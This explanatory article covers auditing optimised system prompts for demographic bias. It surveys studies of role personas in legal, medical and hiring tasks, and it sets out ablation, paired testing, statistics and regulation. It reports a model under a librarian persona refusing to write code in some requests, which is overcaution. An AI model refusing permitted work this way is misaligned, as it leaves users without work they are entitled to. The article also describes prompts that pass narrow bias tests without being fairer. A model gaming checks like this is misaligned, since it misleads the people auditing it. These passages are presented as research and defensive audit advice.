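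In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 Swiss court decisions in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a party's lawyer, or with no role. The models included fewer of the relevant facts when writing as a party's lawyer than when writing as a judge or with no role. Three annotators with legal training checked ten of the cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries for these cases favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries.

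Besides assigning a role, the defence lawyer's prompt asked for arguments that supported the client and replies to likely counterarguments, so the researchers had partly requested a one-sided summary. An automated count of favourable and unfavourable facts showed only small differences, and by that measure the summaries written without a role favoured the defendant slightly more than the defence lawyer's did. The slant the annotators noticed may have come more from emphasis and argument than from the selection of facts.

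An occupation can also change whether a model attempts a task at all, as the artist persona did with physics questions. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave two newer models a detailed biography of a research librarian, which did not mention coding, and asked them to write programs. Claude Opus 4.8 pointed out that it was a librarian, or made a similar disclaimer, in 55 of 60 responses, and wrote no code in 12 of the 60. Its average test score fell from 0.92 to 0.67. GPT-5.5 showed neither behaviour, and its score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. The researchers noticed the pattern after collecting the data, so it needs a planned replication. Still, the two models differed enough that a developer can't assume a role will have the same effect after a change of model.

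### Occupation and patient identity together

None of these experiments varies both the model's occupation and the demographics of the patient or client, so they can't show whether a physician role makes a model treat men and women, or Black and White patients, less equally. Three other studies come close, but none of them varies the occupation.

In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) had six models diagnose 117 published cases under each of three personas: a female clinician, a male clinician and a clinician of unspecified gender. In over 90% of cases, each model was either right under all three personas or wrong under all three. The models were less consistent about whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer under all three personas in only 59% of cases, and it labelled the patient's gender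 relevant more often under the male persona than under the female one. The study did not change the patient's gender within a case, so it does not show that the models treated women worse under either persona.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, changed the patient's race and sex within otherwise identical cases but kept the model's role the same. In their larger study, which covered 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In this task, the models differed much more in their threshold for strong treatment than in how they treated different groups. One model configuration chose the higher opioid dose for White male patients in 6% of responses, while another chose it for the same patients in 93%.

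The hiring study *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) combined the applicant's gender with different recruiter identities, using 332,044 real job advertisements. Less agreeable recruiters relied less on gender stereotypes when choosing between equally qualified men and women. The identities were personality traits and historical figures, so this study doesn't test occupations either.

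The missing experiment matters because shifting the threshold can change a demographic gap even if the role adds no prejudice. Suppose the model in the triage example scores every woman 10 points lower than a man with the same symptoms.

| Threshold | Emergencies sent, men | Emergencies sent, women | Mild cases sent, men | Mild cases sent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
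| 25 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

At the higher threshold, the model misses one more emergency among the women than among the men. At the lower one, it catches the same number of emergencies in both groups but unnecessarily sends one more man than woman to hospital. The 10-point difference in scores is the same in both rows, but the emergency role replaces a dangerous inequality with a milder one. With other scores, lowering the threshold could just as easily widen the gap in missed emergencies.

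## How to audit an optimised system prompt

An audit of an optimised system prompt has to vary both the model's occupation and the patient's or applicant's demographics. None of the medical studies varied both, and recent hiring studies don't either. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on matched job applications, with every model in the role of an HR hiring manager. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) told every model that it was a candidate screening agent. Both studies measured how models in a role treat applicants, but neither tested the models without the role to see what effect it had.

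A developer can run the missing comparison by following the steps below in order. The early steps take little compute and reduce the number of sentences to test in the later steps, which can take thousands of model calls.

### Inspect the corpus and log the search

If the optimiser starts from a list of sentences, the developer should inspect the list before the search begins. For role sentences, this means counting the occupations, the adjectives attached to each, and any words that name or suggest a social group. It helps to count collected and generated sentences separately. In SPRIG's role category, people collected 43 of the 1,000 sentences and GPT-4o wrote the rest.

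A developer can check a random sample instead of reading all 9,000 sentences. If 1% of the sentences share a problem, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the problem affects only 1% of the sentences in the role category, which is ten sentences, the chance falls to about 29%. The developer should therefore sample the role category separately.

For optimisers that write whole prompts, the developer can instead inspect the starting prompt, the instructions to the writing model and the training cases.

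During the search, the program should log every prompt in every round, its score, and whether each component came from a person, the expansion step or a later mutation. It should also record whether the score came from real benchmarks or a reward model's estimate. A developer can then check whether prompts with a role scored better than similar prompts without it, or whether the role merely appeared alongside a strong instruction. Survival alone is weak evidence that a component is useful, because neutral components can survive by luck. The log also keeps the runners-up, so a developer who rejects the winner can pick another prompt without repeating the search.

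### Ablate each role

The next step is to run the winning prompt in three versions: unchanged, with the role deleted, and with the role replaced by a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "This is a message" for "You are a professor". The third version matters because deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt, and Hu and colleagues attributed some gains from personas to length alone.

Suppose the gap between two groups is 9 points with the role instruction and 4 points after deleting it. If the gap is also 4 points when a neutral sentence replaces the instruction, the role's content is the likely cause of the increase. If the gap is 8 points, most of the increase comes from having any extra sentence there. Testing several neutral sentences guards against one of them having an unusual effect.

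Deleting one role at a time can miss roles that have the same effect. If a prompt contains both "You are a professor" and "You are a strict examiner", and either alone raises the gap to 9 points, deleting just one leaves the gap unchanged and both look harmless. The developer should also delete all the roles together and, if the gap falls, restore them one by one.

The developer should also measure accuracy in the same runs. If a role widens the gap without improving accuracy on new questions, the developer has little reason to keep it. If the prompt has no roles, like SPRIG's three winning prompts of 2026, the developer can ablate each sentence instead.

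### Take the pairs from the real use

A program can check that counterfactual pairs differ only in the intended attribute. For FairGap, Lu and colleagues had a script replace the sentence about the user's gender, age or race in one prompt with the corresponding sentence from the other, and required the two prompts to then match exactly. A similar check can confirm that the system prompts with and without the role are otherwise identical.

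The rest of the input should look like what the product will receive. Karvonen and Marks show why in a study of 111 real CVs from information technology. They changed the names to signal race and gender, and added one of four instructions against discrimination to every prompt. In a simple setting, the racial gap in interview rates was below about 2 percentage points for the four open models they tested.

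They then added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. These three gaps disappeared when the models had to write brief reasoning before deciding. When the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps again, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this test. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. A developer who tests a hiring prompt without the client's own text could easily miss such a gap.

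An audit needs paired inputs because the model's explanations may not reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of its explanations mentioned either. In one example, the model accepted Tamika Williams and listed a military background among her strengths. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

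The test should also use the same decision format as the product. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared 18 models on anonymised CVs and found that measured bias differed depending on whether the models chose between two candidates or scored each candidate for a shortlist. In the shortlist setting, a small shift in scores could change who scored highest and so got a place.

Audit results also depend on how the question is worded. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for pay and pricing advice for Indian technology workers, changing one detail at a time, such as caste, religion or disability. It worded each question in two or three ways and ranked the groups by the figures they received. In English, the lowest rank correlation between any two wordings averaged only about 0.3, so results from a single wording are weak evidence of which groups a model favours.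 The task with the largest gaps also differed by model. It was counter-offers for DeepSeek V3.2 and starting salaries for Sarvam 105B.

A short list of names can also distort results. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a hiring audit with 572 CVs, used only two names per group and acknowledges that its results may depend on which names were chosen. Swapping names also doesn't test the effect of writing style. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) had a model rephrase the same question in the supposed styles of four demographic groups, and another model's accuracy ranged from 60% to 75%. The rephrasing model may have caricatured these styles, so real user messages would make a better test.

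### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A model shortlists applicants from two equally qualified groups, with and without a role in its system prompt.

| System prompt | Group A shortlisted | Group B shortlisted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the role | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| With the role | 55% | 46% | 9 points |

The role appears to add 5 points to the gap. Suppose each of the four percentages comes from 1,000 separate applications. A rate p measured on n independent cases has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the four rates add up, so the standard error of the 5-point increase is

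√[(0.52 × 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.46 × 0.54) / 1,000] ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 3.2, which runs from about −1 to 11 points. If the role had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still turn up about 11% of the time. The result is inconclusive. It would be wrong to report that the role is safe, since the data are also consistent with an 11-point increase.

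The test was too small from the start. Its power, the chance of detecting a real 5-point effect, was only about 35%. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.995 / 0.05² ≈ 3,100 cases

Here 0.995 is the sum of the four p(1 − p) terms. The whole test would take about 12,500 applications.

Pairing lowers this number because much of the noise comes from differences between CVs. Instead of separate applications, the developer uses each CV four times: under a name from each group, with and without the role. With 1 for a shortlisted application and 0 for a rejected one, each CV gives

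d = (A − B with the role) − (A − B without the role)

A CV that is strong enough to succeed in all four versions gives d = 0, and so does one that always fails. Only CVs for which the role changes the difference between A and B add noise. If a share q of CVs have d = +1 or −1, the rest have 0, and the average is δ, the number of CVs needed for 80% power is

n ≈ 7.85 × (q − δ²) / δ²

Suppose d is +1 for 10% of CVs and −1 for 5%. The average of d is still 5 points, but q, the share of CVs where d is not zero, is 15%, so the test needs about 460 CVs. At four model calls per CV, that is about 1,850 calls instead of 12,500. If q were 30% with the same average, the test would need about 930 CVs, or 3,700 calls. A small pilot run can estimate q.

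McNemar's test applies the same idea to the gap under a single prompt, using only the pairs in which the two applicants get different decisions. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo made different decisions for 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the White-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. With b and c for these two counts, the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

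A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the gap of 2.12 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gao and colleagues drew four pairs from each job posting. Because pairs from the same posting aren't fully independent, they also calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole postings. A developer who makes many CVs from a few templates should likewise resample whole templates.

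### Many tests, many false alarms

A developer who wanted to check all 43 of SPRIG's collected roles for bias by gender, race and age would run 43 × 3 = 129 tests. At the 5% level, even if no role had any effect, the expected number of false alarms would be

129 × 0.05 ≈ 6

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving about 0.0004 here. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the racial gaps of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were significant before correction for 14 models but not after it. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect, so the paired test in the worked example would need about 1,140 CVs per role instead of 460.

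Nair and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. Another option is to screen every role at the 5% level and retest the flagged ones on new pairs. If the first screen produced six false alarms, about 0.3 of them on average would pass a retest at the same level.

A prompt that has passed an audit also needs to be tested again when the model changes. Gao and colleagues used the same prompt throughout and found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. Their audit included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. It does show that a newer model can favour a different group from an older one, which is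 also a reason to test for gaps in both directions.

### Two ways to include bias in the search

An audit finds bias after the search has finished, but a developer can also change what the search selects. If F(s) is the fitness score of a system prompt s and G(s) is the measured gap between two groups, a search with a bias limit looks for

the highest F(s) among prompts with |G(s)| ≤ g

where g is the largest gap the developer will accept. For more than two groups, the demographic parity difference could replace |G(s)|.

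Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, studied searches with limits of this kind. In each round, their method ranks prompts that seem to meet the limit by their main score, then places those that fail it below, starting with the closest to the limit. It drops the lower part of the list and tests the rest further. When summarising two sets of news articles, the method achieved over 80% of the score of the best prompt that met the limit on one set and over 90% on the other, compared with 20% to 50% for simpler methods. These tests did not involve demographic bias, but the same ranking works for any measured quantity.

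The other change is to keep every prompt that no other prompt beats. One prompt beats another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and bias and better on at least one. The remaining prompts form the Pareto set. Here is an invented example.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 9 points | Kept |
| B | 79% | 3 points | Kept |
| C | 76% | 1 point | Kept |
| D | 77% | 4 points | Dropped, because B is better on both |

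A search for accuracy alone would return A, while one with a limit of 3 points would return B. Keeping the Pareto set lets the developer see that giving up 1 point of accuracy would narrow the gap by 6 points, and decide whether to accept that trade-off. The method needs enough candidates. *MAGE* (2026), which applies it to accuracy and prompt length, reports that three candidates per round differed too little in accuracy, but five were enough to be informative.

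With either method, it seems safer to measure bias when selecting prompts than to ask a prompt-writing model to improve accuracy and fairness at once. *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) optimised prompts for scoring summaries on four criteria, such as fluency and relevance. When one model gave feedback on all four together, the average specificity rating of its advice fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. In six of ten set-ups, no revised prompt beat the original. All four criteria concerned writing quality, so the problem may be smaller or larger with accuracy and bias.

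### How a search can pass a narrow bias test

If the search uses a bias test to select prompts, it can find prompts that pass the test without making the model treat people more equally. For example, if the test swaps only applicants' names and the corpus contains the sentence "Ignore the applicant's name," a prompt with that sentence may pass even though the model could still respond to other signs of an applicant's demographic group.

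| Invented prompt | Gap when names differ | Gap when college affiliations differ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 points | 5 points |
| With "Ignore the applicant's name" | 0 points | 5 points |

A search with a 2-point limit on the name test would accept the second prompt, although the model still treats applicants differently when another detail suggests their race. Karvonen and Marks tested such details by anonymising CVs and adding membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. College affiliation can signal prestige as well as race, but correcting the models' internal representations of race reduced the gap, which suggests that race played a part.

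A prompt can also pass the audit if it leads the model to make nearly the same decision for everyone. If the model shortlists no one, the gap between groups is zero. Karvonen and Marks had to relax their top-10% instruction for Claude 4 Sonnet because the model had rejected almost all candidates. Reporting each group's shortlisting rate beside the gap exposes this problem.

Luck is a third way through, because the winner's curse applies to bias scores too. Suppose 100 prompts all have a true gap of 5 points, the test uses 500 pairs, and 10% of pairs get different decisions. The standard error is then about 1.4 points. If the errors were independent, the luckiest prompt would appear to have a gap of only about

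5 − 2.5 × 1.4 = 1.5 points

It would pass a 2-point limit by chance. The effect is smaller when the prompts share the same test pairs. A stricter rule, such as requiring the whole confidence interval to lie within the limit, also helps.

The best protection is a final test that the search never uses, with different kinds of pairs. If the search used names, the final test could use affiliations, pronouns and writing styles. A developer who reruns the search after failing the final test needs new pairs, because reusing the old ones would make the test part of the selection.

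Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, offer a way to produce them. Their program is itself a genetic search, but it evolves questions that draw out bias. It asks a model the same question about different groups, takes three answers for each, and has a judging model score the differences. The fitness of a question is

bias × (1 − relevance / 5) × (1 − acknowledgement / 5)

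with each score from 1 to 5. The program halves the result if the difference comes from a refusal. Relevance is high when the attribute properly matters to the answer, as it might in a medical question. Acknowledgement is high when the model discusses the bias openly. A question with scores of 4, 1 and 1 has a fitness of 2.56, above the threshold of 1.8. If acknowledgement were 3, the fitness would be 1.28 and the question would fail.

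One question asked for an email proposing how to split a new company's shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for the user when the user was a man, but an equal 33% each when the user was a woman. Staab and colleagues report that early versions of their program produced questions that misled the judge, so people should check the questions before using them in an audit. As with BiasLens, the results don't show how often ordinary users would get a biased answer.

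### Whether fairness instructions help

Adding a sentence that asks for fairness is much cheaper than changing the search. Nair and colleagues tested this on their starting-salary questions by adding "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to the system prompt. They measured the difference between the figures a and b suggested for two otherwise identical people as

Δ = |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2)

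If a model suggests 1.0 million rupees for one person and 1.2 million for the other, Δ is about 18%. Without the fairness sentence, Δ averaged 20.2% across all the tasks in *RupeeBias*.

The sentence reduced the average difference in 15 of 18 combinations of model and language. The languages were English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The largest fall in English was for Sarvam 105B, from 46.8% to 34.9%. The difference rose very slightly for DeepSeek V3.2 in English, and it rose for GLM 5.1 in both languages.

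Δ doesn't measure direction, so both erratic answers and consistent favouritism raise it. Sarvam 105B's ranking of groups was among the least consistent of the nine models, so part of its improvement may come from steadier answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had a fairly low average difference, 12.0%, but the most consistent ranking. An auditor should therefore also report whether the same groups are repeatedly disadvantaged.

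Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points even with fairness instructions in place, so such an instruction may not be enough. The instructions may still have helped, since the gaps might have been larger without them. A developer should test a fairness sentence by ablation with realistic inputs, like any other component. A search with a bias limit would also be more likely to keep the sentence if it works.

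For open models, Karvonen and Marks found a more reliable remedy. They identified directions for race and gender in the model's activations and moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. In realistic hiring tests, this kept gaps between groups below 2.5 points and usually below 1. Accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

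Removing a gender direction had the opposite effect in FairGap, making recommendations for women and men diverge further. The methods and tasks differed. FairGap removed the direction entirely, which Karvonen and Marks found could badly damage Gemma 3 models, and it tested ranked lists of ten films, which can change in more ways than a yes-or-no decision. A developer who uses such a method still has to measure the outputs, because a low internal bias score doesn't guarantee that they are fair.

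### What public rules require

US federal purchasing guidance comes closest to covering system prompts directly. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies buying language models to request at least an acceptable use policy, model or system documentation, resources for users and a way to report problems. Agencies may also request system prompts and the results of bias tests. The memorandum concerns truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and its example of a bias test uses pairs of political prompts, so a vendor could satisfy it without testing for gender or racial bias. Hickok (2026) criticises it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memorandum took effect in December 2025 and lapses after two years unless the Office decides otherwise.

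New York City's Local Law 144 is more specific about demographic bias. It covers automated tools that replace or substantially assist an employer's judgement in hiring and promotion. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers must have these tools audited for their effects by sex, race and ethnicity and publish the results, but the city's guidance doesn't require them to act on the findings. An audit of the whole tool could reveal a gap between groups without showing whether a role instruction caused it.

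The state comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency has since gained funding and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement across the agency's work.

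An ablation could also matter under general discrimination law. JD Supra describes a New York State standard in which one factor is whether another practice could serve the same business need with a less discriminatory effect. If removing the role from a hiring prompt narrows the gap between groups without reducing accuracy, the prompt without the role may be such a practice.

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires conformity assessments and continued monitoring, as Gao and colleagues note. The Act takes effect in stages, so a company also has to check which of these duties already apply to it.
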